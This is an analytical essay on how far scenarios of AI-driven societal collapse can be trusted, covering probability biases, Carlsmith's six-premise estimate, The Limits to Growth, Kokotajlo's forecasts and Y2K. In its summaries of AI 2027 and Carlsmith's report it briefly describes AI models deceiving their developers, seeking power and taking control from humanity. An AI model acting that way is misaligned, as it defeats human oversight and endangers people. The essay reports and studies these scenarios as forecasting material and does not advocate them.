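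Stricter rules also make success more informative. Suppose a team of engineers, economists and officials tries to write a collapse scenario in which they all agree that every step is consistent with what they know. They might succeed 90 per cent of the time if the collapse is coming, but only 30 per cent of the time if it is not. Success would then raise a 5 per cent probability of collapse to about 14 per cent, and failure would lower it to less than 1 per cent. Few published collapse stories have faced a test they were likely to fail. The AI Futures Project came close when it discovered that its imagined pause in AI development required technology that did not exist.

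An unexpected mechanism can be more useful than a coherent story. Suppose engineers check the grid scenario and discover that the only instructions for restarting the grid are on computers that need its electricity. If the chance of finding such a flaw were 40 per cent in a world where the collapse is coming and 10 per cent otherwise, the discovery would raise the probability of collapse from 5 per cent to about 17 per cent, and the engineers would also know what to repair.

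Calculation can sometimes uncover a mechanism too. In 1982, while studying how a nuclear war would affect the atmosphere, the atmospheric scientists Paul Crutzen and John Birks worked out that smoke from the fires could block much of the sunlight. Earlier studies had largely overlooked this effect. Other scientists could check their estimate because it used measurements of how much smoke fires produce. Scientists still disagree about how much the smoke would cool the climate.

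## Why do detailed scenarios seem more likely than they are?

A coherent story about collapse is weak evidence that the collapse is coming, but many readers find such stories very convincing. Psychologists have studied why since the 1970s. People tend to judge a story by how well its parts fit together, and an extra detail can improve the fit while making the whole story less likely. Someone who divides a story into many small steps and multiplies their probabilities can easily make the opposite error and end up with a number that is too low.

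### What a detail does to a probability

Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely ways the rest of the century could go, and a society collapses in 50 of them. In 20 of those 50, the collapse follows a cyberattack on electricity grids. The chance of collapse is 5 per cent, and the chance of an attack followed by collapse is 2 per cent. The second figure can never exceed the first, because every future that contains both events also contains the collapse. This is the conjunction rule:

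P(A and B) ≤ P(A).

Details mislead people partly because they can raise the chance of collapse if those details come true, which is different from the chance of the whole story. Suppose the attack happens in 100 of the 1,000 futures, and collapse follows in 20 of those. The chance of collapse if there is an attack is then 20 per cent, four times the overall chance of collapse. A reader who has just pictured the attack may have something like this 20 per cent in mind. But the attack probably won't happen, and the chance of both the attack and the collapse is still 2 per cent.

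### The forecasters in Istanbul

Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, named violations of this rule the conjunction fallacy. In July 1982 the two psychologists tested 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul. Most were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two superpowers would suspend relations.

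The average estimate was 0.14 per cent for the suspension alone and 0.47 per cent for the invasion and the suspension together. These are geometric means, which limit the influence of a few very high answers. The longer story therefore seemed more than three times as likely as one of its parts. The forecasters also put the probability of a 30 per cent fall in American oil consumption at 0.22 per cent, and that of the same fall together with a dramatic rise in oil prices at 0.36 per cent. All these estimates are well below 1 per cent, so the experiment does not show that a good story can make experts expect an unlikely event.

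The effect depends largely on whether the parts seem to cause or explain one another. In another experiment, 58 per cent of students thought that a randomly chosen man was more likely to be over 55 and have had a heart attack than just to have had a heart attack. Only 29 per cent made the error when the question involved two unrelated men, one who was over 55 and another who had had a heart attack. A collapse scenario consists mostly of causal links, so it should produce the error especially often.

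### Did people misread the question?

The Istanbul result has a more charitable explanation. Each forecaster saw only one version of the question, and Poland was under martial law at the time. A forecaster who read about an invasion might have realised that relations were in more danger than she had thought. In that case, the people who saw the short question made the mistake, because they didn't think of Poland. A scenario about AI could likewise point out something a reader had overlooked, and she would then be right to raise her estimate.

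This explanation doesn't work when the same person compares both versions. In the best-known example, Tversky and Kahneman described Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who cares about social justice. They asked 142 students whether she was more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. Eighty-five per cent chose the second answer, which cannot be right.

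Some students might have assumed that "bank teller" meant one who was not a feminist. Tversky and Kahneman therefore changed the first option to a bank teller "whether or not" she is active in the feminist movement, and 57 per cent still rated the longer description as more likely. Training reduced the error but did not eliminate it. Of 64 graduate students who had taken several statistics courses, 36 per cent made the error when asked to rate each statement.

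The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer argued that many such errors disappear when people are asked how many cases there are instead of how probable one case is. Collins, in *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky*, considers this one of the main points in their long dispute. Tversky and Kahneman's own results partly support Gigerenzer. When they asked students what percentage of men in a survey had had heart attacks, and what percentage were over 55 and had had heart attacks, 65 per cent wrongly gave the second group the higher figure. When they asked how many out of 100 men, only 25 per cent did. The error rate fell to 11 per cent when students also estimated how many of the 100 were over 55.

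In 2001 Kahneman, one of his critics, Ralph Hertwig, and a third psychologist, Barbara Mellers, ran tests that both sides had agreed on in advance. People often still made the error with wording that Hertwig had expected to prevent it, and the two sides continued to disagree about why. In 2010 the economists Gary Charness, Edi Karni and Dan Levin repeated the Linda experiment and found that small payments for a correct answer reduced the error, and that letting people discuss the question in groups of three reduced it much further.

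The fallacy is therefore real but avoidable. Someone who reads a single collapse scenario, with no reason to compare it with a shorter version, is in roughly the same position as the Istanbul forecasters. She could protect herself by asking how many of 1,000 possible futures involve any collapse of society, and then how many involve this particular one.

### Imagining an outcome

People may also think an event is more likely after simply imagining it. *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event* (Carroll, 1978) describes an experiment with 97 students before the 1976 American presidential election. Students who had imagined Jimmy Carter winning rated his chances higher than did those who had imagined Gerald Ford winning. A second experiment, about a college football team's coming season, had a similar result.

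Earlier studies had asked people to explain an imaginary event, so the effect might have come from the causes they invented. Carroll proposed a simpler reason, the availability heuristic, by which people treat an event as likely if it comes to mind easily. The students learned nothing new about the election from the exercise, so they had no good reason to change their expectations. But a win for either candidate was an ordinary event that anyone could picture, so the experiment cannot show how much imagining an unprecedented event, such as the collapse of a society run by AI, would change people's expectations.

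Carroll's result applies equally to reassuring stories. A reader who pictured retired clerks coming back to process welfare payments would probably think recovery more likely. But stories in which AI causes some trouble and institutions cope are less exciting, so fewer people write them and readers imagine that outcome less often.

### Listing the ways it could happen

A writer can also make an outcome seem likelier by listing different ways it could happen. Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, argue that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, not to the events themselves. Each description has a certain amount of support, meaning how strong the evidence for it seems. If *s* stands for support, the judged probability of A rather than B is:

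*s*(A) / (*s*(A) + *s*(B)).

Replacing a general description of an event with a list of specific cases, which psychologists call unpacking, usually makes the event seem more likely. In one experiment, students estimated a 58 per cent probability that a death was from natural causes. Other students estimated the probabilities of heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, and their answers added up to 73 per cent.

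Suppose a reader gives "AI causes a collapse" a support of 1 and "AI does not cause a collapse" a support of 9, so she puts the chance of collapse at 10 per cent. Then she reads a report that describes a long outage, mass unemployment and an automated war, and gives them supports of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.5. The total support for collapse is now 2, and her estimate rises to 2/11, or 18 per cent. If she then reads an equally detailed list of reasons why society might survive, and the support for survival doubles to 18, her estimate returns to 10 per cent. She may have learned something from each list, but much of the change in her estimate came from the order in which she read them.

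The formula is probably too simple. It implies that when there are only two possibilities, people's probabilities for them add up to 100 per cent, but *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment*, by Idson, Krantz and colleagues, found totals both above and below that. These results cast doubt on how the formula converts support into a probability more than on the idea that unpacking a possibility increases its support.

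People also forget what a list leaves out. *Managing Overconfidence*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, describes a study in which managers in the hospitality industry estimated the probabilities of twelve causes of a problem. When researchers removed six of the causes from the list, very little of the probability given to those six moved to the "all other" category, although all of it should have. Someone who reads five scenarios for the future of AI may similarly give too little probability to everything the five leave out.

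### Do several scenarios help?

Planners often recommend writing several scenarios so that people don't become too attached to one. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who studied political experts' forecasts for about twenty years, tested this by asking experts to imagine different futures for Canada, including its break-up, and for the Japanese economy. According to Econlib (2006), the experts' probabilities added up to about 100 per cent before the exercise. Afterwards, their probabilities for Canada added up to 158 per cent on average, although only one of the outcomes could happen. The experts also became less accurate, because they raised their probabilities for events that did not occur.

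The experts who made this error most were foxes judging their own speciality. Tetlock calls people who draw on many different ideas foxes, and people who apply one big theory to everything hedgehogs. Foxes usually forecast better, but they may have done worse here because they could think of convincing details for every outcome, while the hedgehogs dismissed the stranger ones. Dividing every figure by 1.58 would bring the total back to 100 per cent, so an outcome at 40 per cent would fall to about 25. But this would not correct the error if some stories had persuaded the experts more than others.

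In *Multiple scenario development*, Schoemaker (1993) reached a more favourable conclusion about scenarios. He asked business students to forecast strategic issues they had chosen, such as a company's profit margin or market share, and to give a range around each forecast. They gave wider ranges after working with scenarios. People's ranges are usually too narrow, so this was probably an improvement. Schoemaker suggests that scenarios work by using one bias, such as the conjunction fallacy, to counteract another, overconfidence.

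Tetlock and Schoemaker may have observed the same effect in different tasks. In both, imagining more futures made more of them seem possible. In Schoemaker's task, a student who was sure a company's market share would stay between 20 and 25 per cent could widen the range to 12 to 30 without contradicting himself. Tetlock's experts had to divide 100 per cent among separate outcomes, so when they raised one probability they had to lower another, and they failed to do so. Scenarios are therefore more likely to help someone who is too sure of one number than someone who has to estimate the probability of each of several stories.

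Even the effect of scenarios on confidence is uncertain. Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues (2014), in *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions*, cite a 1996 experiment by Kuhn and Sniezek in which psychology students forecast matters such as world population and the murder rate in Chicago over five decades. Those who used scenarios became more confident than a control group, whereas Schoemaker's students became less confident. Schoemaker had no control group, so his students might have widened their ranges just because he asked them twice. Schoemaker's students also knew more about their subjects, and perhaps people need some knowledge to see how a forecast could go wrong.

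Phadnis and colleagues studied real experts advising American transport agencies on highways, railways, ports and other projects. At a port, the experts changed 198 of 285 judgements after considering several scenarios, but their average confidence barely moved, from 81.1 to 81.4 per cent. Experts rated a project higher if it had proved useful in the scenario they worked with, and lower if it had not. After seeing several scenarios, they also preferred more flexible ways of investing. This study had no control group either, but it suggests that an official who works through only a collapse scenario will favour whatever would have helped in that scenario.

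A little training may prevent the error Tetlock found. Collins, in *Better forecasting*, describes a later forecasting tournament in which some forecasters learned to develop scenarios and others learned to reason with probabilities. The scenario training included checking that the probabilities of all the options added up to 100 per cent. The training took less than an hour a year, and Collins considers the programme a rare case in which teaching people about their biases improved their judgement. Because the lessons covered several techniques, imagining futures may have contributed little to the improvement. Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues (2023), in *The value of experiments in futures and foresight science*, count 23 methods of creating scenarios and report that researchers have tested few of them.

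### Six steps and three routes

Some arithmetic shows how far a story's probability can differ from the impression it makes. Suppose a collapse scenario has six steps, and each is 80 per cent likely if the earlier ones have happened. Every step looks like a safe bet, but the chance that all six happen is:

0.8⁶ = 0.262, or about 26 per cent.

Suppose a scenario has six steps, and each has an 80 per cent chance of happening if the earlier ones do. The whole chain then has a 26 per cent chance, so a reader who thinks the ending is about as likely as each step will overestimate it by a factor of about three. Small changes in the chance of each step also make a large difference to the result. The whole chain has a 53 per cent chance if each step has a 90 per cent chance, but only a 12 per cent chance if each has 70.

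But the same outcome might have other causes. Suppose there are three independent routes to collapse, each with six steps of this kind. The chance that at least one of them leads to collapse is:

1 − (1 − 0.262)³ = 0.598, or about 60 per cent.

Collapse could be likely even if the first scenario is not. Tversky and Kahneman warned in 1983 that scenarios would lead people to judge an outcome that depends on a series of likely steps as more likely than an equally probable one that could happen in many unlikely ways. A careful plan, for example, can fail for many reasons, each too improbable to make a convincing story.

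The figure of 60 per cent assumes that the routes are independent, but routes to an AI collapse would not be. They might all require, for instance, that companies give AI a great deal of control. If the three routes share their first step, the chance that at least one leads to collapse is about 56 per cent. If they share the first five and differ only in the last, it is about 33 per cent, not much more than for a single route. Anyone who lists ten routes to disaster should therefore check how many steps they share.

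### The multiple-stage fallacy

Around 2016 Yudkowsky used the term "multiple-stage fallacy" for dividing an event into many stages, giving each a moderate probability and multiplying the probabilities to get a very small number. His example was a 2015 article by the statistician Nate Silver, who listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination. At 50 per cent each, Trump's chance came to about 2 per cent, but he won the nomination in 2016.

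The reasoning behind the 2 per cent estimate had a weakness, although one surprising result does not prove the estimate wrong. A candidate who survived the first few stages would have turned out to be stronger than most people thought, so his chances at later stages should have been higher. If the six probabilities had been 50, 60, 70, 80, 90 and 90 per cent, the total would have been about 14 per cent. People may also be reluctant to call a step 95 per cent likely even when it is. Six steps at 95 per cent give a total of 74 per cent, and lowering each to 80 per cent reduces the total to 26 per cent. A list of stages can also leave out other routes to the same result.

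If an outcome requires all six steps, and each step's probability is estimated assuming the earlier steps have happened, multiplying the probabilities gives the correct result, however small it is.

### Carlsmith's estimate

The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith made the best-known estimate of this kind in a 2021 report for Open Philanthropy, which funds research on AI risk. He asked how likely power-seeking AI systems were to permanently disempower humanity by 2070. He split this scenario into six premises and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier ones were true.

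| Premise | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| People can affordably build AI that plans, understands its situation and is highly capable | 65% | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to build and use it | 80% | 52% |
| Making it safe is much harder than making it dangerous but attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some of these systems seek power and do great damage | 65% | 14% |
| The problem grows until nearly all of humanity loses power permanently | 40% | 5.4% |
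| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith's result was therefore about 5 per cent. His premises are broad, and the fourth and fifth cover many possible sequences of events, so the table is unlike the single detailed story that misled the forecasters in Istanbul. The estimate leaves out disasters that do not involve AI seeking power, such as a war that people start with AI weapons. Its endpoint is permanent disempowerment, which might not involve the collapse of society.

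Nate Soares, who then ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky works, thought Carlsmith's figure much too low and put the risk above 75 per cent. He later argued that disaster is the default and that humanity survives only if several difficult things all go right, so survival is now the outcome that requires a chain of steps. If survival needs six things and each is 80 per cent likely, the chance of survival is 26 per cent and the chance of disaster is 74 per cent. Which outcome looks unlikely can therefore depend on which one is divided into steps. Soares's argument is open to the same objection as Carlsmith's, because his list may leave out some ways to survive.

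Other reviewers thought Carlsmith's figure was much too high. The philosopher David Thorstad put the risk far below 1 per cent. The six premises could not settle such a large disagreement, but reviewers could use them to show which steps they disputed.

In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his estimate to more than 10 per cent. Even certainty about the first premise would have raised the total only to about 8 per cent, so he must have given a later premise a higher probability or allowed for something outside the chain. Raising the two premises at 40 per cent to 60 per cent would bring the total to about 12 per cent, and nobody can measure the probability of either one to within 20 percentage points.

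## How have earlier collapse and AI scenarios compared with events?

Some older scenarios about collapse and AI describe years that have now arrived, so readers can compare them with events. They were fairly accurate about near-term trends and technology, and less accurate about how governments and the public would behave. Most of their catastrophic endings are still in the future, so events have neither confirmed nor refuted them.

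### *The Limits to Growth*

The best-documented collapse scenario comes from *The Limits to Growth* (1972), a book by Donella Meadows, Dennis Meadows, Jørgen Randers and William Behrens. The Club of Rome, an international group of scientists, officials and business people, commissioned it. *The Limits to Growth* used a computer model called World3 to calculate how population, industrial output, food, services, non-renewable resources and pollution affect one another over time. Donella Meadows and her colleagues varied the model's assumptions to produce twelve scenarios. They wanted to understand how such a system behaves rather than make exact predictions.

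The standard run, or "business as usual", continues the habits of the late 20th century. *Update to Limits to Growth* (Herrington, 2021) explains that as resources become scarce in this scenario, industry has to put more of its capital into extracting them. This leaves less for farming, health care, schools and new factories, so food and services decline, and then population does. According to Resilience, a website that covers environmental limits, industrial output in the standard run starts to fall in the mid-2020s and population in the mid-2030s. If the resources are doubled, pollution causes the collapse instead.

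Economists objected that World3 has no prices. When a material becomes scarce, its price rises, which encourages people to use less of it or find a substitute. Herrington answers that even the scenarios with very optimistic assumptions about technology end in decline unless people's priorities also change. But those scenarios come from the same model, so they can't be used to rebut an objection to how it works. Randers later conceded that fossil fuels were more plentiful than assumed in the standard run.

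Herrington compared four scenarios with real data on ten variables, and counted how often each scenario was the closest match.

| Scenario | What happens later | Times closest |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | Collapse from lack of resources | 4 |
| Business as usual with twice the resources | Collapse from pollution | 6 |
| Very rapid technological progress | Moderate decline | 7 |
| Rapid progress and new social priorities | Population and welfare level off | 3 |

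A tie counts for each scenario involved, and for two variables no scenario was close enough. Graham Turner's earlier comparisons had favoured business as usual, but he used the 1972 version of the model and did not test the scenario with doubled resources. Herrington used a version that the modellers had adjusted to later data, so her results show a revised model doing well for about thirty years rather than the original doing well for fifty.

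The scenarios often differed very little in how closely they matched the data. On human welfare, the technology scenario ranked first only because its rate of change was off by 40 per cent, within Herrington's limit of 50, while two others were off by 62 and 67 per cent. She notes that another year or two of data could change the order. Of the two scenarios that matched most often, one ends in collapse and the other in a moderate decline, and she calls her findings inconclusive on whether a collapse will follow.

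A model's fit with the data before a turning point does not show what happens after it. Suppose two identical cars set off along a motorway, one with 20 litres of fuel and the other with 40, and each uses 10 litres per 100 kilometres. Their records for the first 150 kilometres would be identical, although one will stop at 200 kilometres and the other at 400. Only the fuel gauges would show the difference. The equivalent for the world is measuring the remaining resources and the build-up of lasting pollution, which Pasqualino, Jones and colleagues (2015) say in *Understanding Global Systems Today* is difficult with the available data. By Herrington's account, they also found that society had invested more in reducing pollution, growing food and providing services than the doubled-resources scenario assumed. A model that underestimates these balancing responses could match many trends and still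 be wrong about the collapse.

*Recalibration of limits to growth* (Nebel, Kling and colleagues, 2024) adjusted the model's inputs to fit recent data better, and the model still projected much the same collapse. Most of the peaks were higher and came a few years later. Better data can reasonably lead to a later date, but if every recalibration postponed the peak, the model's projections could never be tested.

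The next ten years should therefore test the standard run better than the past fifty have. If industrial output and food per person keep rising through the 2030s, the standard run will have been wrong about the timing and probably about the mechanism. A fall in output would support it only if extracting resources had taken capital from the rest of the economy, since a war or a financial crisis could also make output fall.

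### Kokotajlo's picture of 2026

Kokotajlo's *What 2026 looks like* (2021) appeared more than a year before ChatGPT. He wrote an imaginary history of 2022, then wrote 2023 as if that history had happened, and continued this way to 2026. He expected the real world to diverge from the story quickly. In *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, Collier (2026) reviewed the results with him.

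| In the story | What happened |
|---|---|
| By 2024 the US and China fight over chips, with export controls | Right, but the main US controls came in late 2022 |
| In 2024 new factories start to ease the chip shortage | Wrong: the shortage got worse |
| In 2025 developers make AI work longer on each answer instead of making it bigger | Largely right |
| In 2025 AI matches experts at Diplomacy, a board game about negotiation | Early: an AI did well in 2022, against people who didn't know what it was |
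| In 2026 AI assistants do serious paid work, after training on games | Right about the assistants, wrong about the games |
| By 2026 the internet has split into four territories, each with its own censorship and propaganda | Wrong |

The prediction about longer-running AI is the most impressive. Kokotajlo imagined "bureaucracies" of several AI models that pass work to one another and check it. Many agents now operate in a similar way. He told Collier that he had simply asked what the obvious next step was and had been rather lucky with the exact years.

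Some claims are too vague to score. "The hype is building" would be true of almost any year in the 2020s. Kokotajlo thinks he overestimated how fast companies would build chip factories, but admits he gave too few numbers for anyone to judge by how much. He told Collier that he had basically been wrong about propaganda, but that the effect might be as large as he predicted without anyone noticing. A prediction can't be counted as correct if nobody can observe whether it came true.

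*Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025) grades 35 claims about 2022 to 2024. Nineteen were completely right, nine were ambiguous or partly right, and seven were wrong. The completely right share fell from seven out of nine for 2022 to seven out of 16 for 2024. The grader spent about an hour grading the claims and relied mostly on intuition, so another person might well get different totals.

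The same grader had the impression that the technical claims were more accurate than those about society. This matters for collapse arguments because they also make claims about society. The parts of Kokotajlo's story closest to a breakdown were the divided internet, the flood of propaganda and the paralysed Western governments, whose citizens called it a miracle that the United States was not in a civil war. He was roughly right about AI assistants, but the social split he expected AI to cause did not happen.

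The published story also lacks an ending. Kokotajlo later explained that AI took over in his unfinished draft for 2027, and that he expected AI to transform the world completely between 2027 and 2029. Readers who found the published years believable may not have realised what he thought would follow. Those dates are now on record, so people can check them too.

### *AI 2027*

Kokotajlo and four co-authors published *AI 2027* in April 2025. It follows an invented American company, OpenBrain, where each generation of AI models speeds up the research that produces the next. In late 2027, researchers find evidence that the company's best model is deceiving them, and the story splits into two endings. In one, OpenBrain carries on, and AI takes control and kills nearly everyone in 2030. In the other, the company goes back to a model that people can monitor, and humanity survives, but a small committee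 holds enormous power.

The dates depended partly on models of AI's "time horizon", the length of task that AI can complete, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In June 2025 titotal, the author of "Slopworld 2035", criticised those models in detail. His main target was a version in which each doubling of the time horizon takes 10 per cent less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes five months, infinitely many doublings take only:

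5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 5 / (1 − 0.9) = 50 months.

This makes the answer depend strangely little on how good AI is today. Going from 15-minute tasks to 1,000-hour tasks takes about twelve doublings, or 36 months. Starting from one-minute tasks would take about sixteen doublings but only 41 months, five months longer. With a steady five-month doubling time, the four extra doublings would add 20 months.

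titotal argued that neither the data nor theory gave good support for this acceleration. He also drew several curves that fitted the same few data points and led to very different futures, which is the problem World3 has with its turning point. And he pointed out that a graph the authors had circulated did not match their own model.

The authors thanked him and corrected some mistakes, but defended using imperfect models alongside judgement. They have since accepted more of the criticism. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) describes time horizons as having a huge weakness, because people disagree strongly about the acceleration and different assumptions produce vastly different dates. The authors now also extrapolate from AI companies' revenue and from how much AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo finds it striking that all three methods gave him nearly the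 same date. This agreement is weaker support than it seems, because he chose the inputs for all three, and the authors acknowledge that their existing views may have influenced those choices.

### The authors' own grades

The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) concludes that progress in 2025 was about 65 per cent as fast as in the scenario. OpenAI's yearly revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. But on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, the best score had risen from 72 per cent to only 74.5 per cent by the middle of 2025, below the predicted 85 per cent.

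The overall figure depends on the averaging method. Seven of the 15 numerical predictions concern computing power, which grew mostly on schedule. Counting all 15 equally gives an average pace of 75 per cent and a median of 84 per cent. The AI Futures Project averages by category instead, because it thinks computing power is a weaker indicator of progress than AI's abilities. That is sensible, but its figure would be more convincing if the group had published its method along with the scenario.

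In August 2026, the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* put AI progress at 70 to 90 per cent of the scenario's pace, with a single estimate of about 75 per cent. The update left out some older predictions, including the disappointing benchmark scores from 2025, so this figure does not necessarily mean that AI has started to catch up with the scenario. AI Futures Project had posted no newer grading by late November 2026.

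At 75 per cent of the predicted pace, an event that the scenario places 20 months after publication would happen after about 27 months. From this, the authors calculate that AI could take over programming at a leading company in mid-2027. The calculation assumes that events are following the scenario's path, only more slowly, which is less certain for politics than for technology. The authors describe their section on mid-2026 as "more of a miss", because in the scenario China merges its AI projects into a national effort, which it has apparently not done.

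These grades cover revenue, computing power, test scores and products, but not an AI taking control from people or the deaths that follow. A commenter on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* pointed out that nobody can grade the claims about whether AI has safe aims until something goes badly wrong. A two-year scorecard for *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay series by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, has the same gap. It marks his prediction of a lasting American lead in algorithms as wrong, but lists an "intelligence explosion" and superintelligence as pending.

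Collier asked Kokotajlo how much his earlier success should increase her trust in *AI 2027*, and he replied, "Certainly not zero, but not infinite either." He had foreseen several steps in the technology, but *AI 2027* includes more steps and stranger ones. His record is a good reason to take him seriously about what AI developers will do next, but it is much weaker evidence about whether an AI would try to seize power, whether people would stop it, or whether society would collapse.

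### Predictions that change events

People who read a prediction can also change what happens. A self-fulfilling prediction helps cause the event it describes. If enough customers believe a sound bank will fail, they withdraw their money, and it fails. The Citrini memo may have had a small effect of this kind on the shares of companies it named as victims. A self-defeating prediction leads people to prevent the event. If officials warn that a reservoir will be empty by August, residents may save enough water to keep it from running dry.

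A scenario about AI could make the events it describes more likely or less likely. A government that reads about a race with China might decide to race, or it might negotiate. JD Vance, the US vice-president, said in 2025 that he had read *AI 2027*, so such scenarios do reach people with the power to act on them.

In August 2026 the authors announced that their dates assume AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, with no deliberate slowdown. This makes their forecasts harder to score. If governments hold AI back and it arrives late, the forecast will not have been wrong, because its condition was not met. This is fair only if the authors say beforehand what would count as a slowdown. Otherwise they could explain almost any delay as the result of one.

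### The year 2000 problem

The year 2000 problem is the best-known possible case of a self-defeating prediction. To save memory, programmers had stored years as two digits, so many programs could not tell 2000 from 1900. In 1999, such a program might calculate the age of someone born in 1960 as 99 − 60 = 39, but a year later it would get 00 − 60 = −60. In 1993 the engineer Peter de Jager warned of widespread failures, and some people later predicted long blackouts, bank runs and food shortages. Governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars on checks and repairs.

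Electricity, banking and food supplies continued as usual after 1 January 2000, though some computer systems had faults. An American system for processing spy satellite images failed, and a program at a hospital laboratory in Sheffield miscalculated women's ages and gave more than 150 of them wrong results in tests for Down's syndrome.

The lack of serious Y2K failures could mean that the warnings were a false alarm or that the repairs worked. Both explanations predict a quiet New Year in places that made the repairs, so the places that made few are more informative. Italy, Russia and South Korea started late and spent much less than the United States or Britain, yet they had few serious problems. Many small businesses did nothing and suffered little. This is strong evidence against the predictions of general breakdown.

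It is weaker evidence that the repairs were a waste, because the organisations that did most of them also had the most to repair. Suppose 1 per cent of well-prepared organisations had a serious failure, compared with 4 per cent of unprepared ones. If the prepared organisations were banks with millions of lines of old code, perhaps 30 per cent of them would have failed without repairs. Preparation would then have prevented failures in 29 per cent of them, almost ten times the 3 per cent suggested by comparing the two groups.

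Repairs also helped people who had not paid for them. Italian offices used software that American companies had already corrected, and countries that started late could copy others' solutions. A shop that ignored the problem still benefited when its bank and power company fixed theirs. Comparing organisations that made repairs with those that did not therefore underestimates the value of repairs to shared systems. A fairer comparison would be between similar organisations that used the same software, some with the corrections and some without.

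The most direct evidence came from engineers who set the clocks forward on unrepaired systems. When Chrysler did this at a car factory, the security system shut down and nobody could get in or out. Such tests show what a particular system would have done, but not whether many failures would have spread or how quickly staff would have fixed them.

The moderate warning about the year 2000, that many programs would fail unless someone repaired them, was right, and it prompted repairs that prevented some of those failures. The warning of social collapse would probably have been wrong even without most of the repairs. The case therefore does not justify dismissing all warnings about AI, because the repairs mattered, nor does it show that warnings prevent collapse, because there was probably no collapse to prevent. The problem was also unusually easy to organise around because everyone knew the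 fault and the deadline, whereas the failures that collapse scenarios attribute to AI have no known deadline.

### Which scenarios do people remember?

Even a careful comparison of one scenario with events can mislead if people chose that scenario because it did well. Suppose 1,000 people each answer ten yes-or-no questions about the future by tossing a coin. On average, about 55 of them will get at least eight right, and about one will get all ten. If everyone then talks about that person, she will seem good at forecasting even though she only guessed.

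Luck alone is a poor explanation of Kokotajlo's results, because many of his claims were far more specific than a coin toss. But later accounts make the results sound better than they were. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, by his co-author Scott Alexander, sums up the 2021 essay with "He got it all right", then admits that this is not literally true and lists some misses. The summary of *AI 2027* in Manuel's forum post of the same name gives "previous forecasting successes" as one of the scenario's foundations. A reader who saw only such descriptions would not know about the propaganda or the divided internet.

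In 2021 Kokotajlo challenged critics to produce a story from the same year that was as detailed as his and more accurate. The challenge is reasonable, but knowing how all such stories did would be more useful. He wrote his for a workshop where participants were writing imaginary futures. Someone could collect every story from that workshop, including the dull and forgotten ones, and score them by the same rules. The average score would be a better measure of the method than the best story, which shows only how well the method can work.

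A fair record needs a list of predictions fixed before the results are known. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, has published such a list each year since 2018 and graded it afterwards. Of 69 predictions, 33 were right, 13 were partly right and 23 were wrong, which gives a score of 57 per cent if partial successes count as half. The grading is the report's own, but publishing the list in advance prevents failures from being quietly dropped. Here too, predictions about AI developers have been more accurate than those about governments and dealmakers.

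Surveys provide another fixed list of predictions to check. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* examines a survey of forecasts made in advance. According to the AI Futures Project, respondents expected a score of 88 per cent on SWE-bench Verified by the end of 2025, but the actual score was 81. They also predicted only about half of the revenue that leading AI companies earned. Someone who remembered only one of these questions would think the group had been too optimistic about AI or too cautious, depending on the question.

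Sceptics also choose their examples selectively. As Herrington points out, *The Limits to Growth* said that growth would stop before 2100 unless the world changed course. Critics have dismissed it for decades for supposedly predicting that resources would run out by 1990. Biologist Paul Ehrlich did wrongly predict in 1968 that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s. His mistake belongs in the record of collapse predictions, but it does not represent all of them.

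Nobody would be left to record a correct prediction of human extinction, so every such prediction whose date has passed will look like a failure to anyone alive to check it, whether the danger was large or small. Societal collapse usually leaves survivors, so a record of failed collapse predictions is more informative. But if a worldwide collapse destroyed libraries and universities, the survivors might have little interest in who had predicted it.

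## How can a scenario be tested and used when its probability is unknown?

The record of earlier predictions does not give a reliable probability that AI will cause a society to collapse. People can still check the individual steps of a collapse scenario and look for policies that make sense whether the probability is high or low.

### Steps and barriers

In a paper dated October 2026, Sienicki and Sienicki describe what they call a pathway-and-barrier approach. The analyst divides a scenario into a starting failure, its spread to other systems, failed attempts to stop it, failed recovery and a permanent outcome. For each step, the analyst must provide separate evidence, look for barriers, such as a spare system or a trained crew, and explain why they would fail.

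Suppose a fault in one AI model shuts down twelve countries' grids for a year, as in the earlier scenario, and government and trade then break down for decades.

| Step | Evidence so far | Barrier | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start: a fault in one model stops twelve grids | A faulty update crashed 8.5 million computers in 2024, but it was not AI | Different models, or updates on different days | The twelve grids turn out to use different models |
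| Spread: water, phones and fuel supplies fail | Long power cuts have disrupted all three | Generators, batteries and stored fuel | Waterworks run for a month on their own power in a drill |
| Failed intervention: nobody can run the grids without the model | Mixed results on lost skill among doctors, whose work is very different | Manual controls and trained crews | Crews run part of a grid by hand in a drill |
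| Failed recovery: no power for a year | Puerto Rico's last homes waited almost 11 months in 2017–18, but Spain and Portugal needed about a day in 2025 | Spare parts, older software and foreign help | Engineers restart a grid without the model or power from abroad |
| Lasting outcome: no government or trade for decades | None from a power cut | Surviving skills, and countries that still have power | Societies rebuild after losses on this scale |

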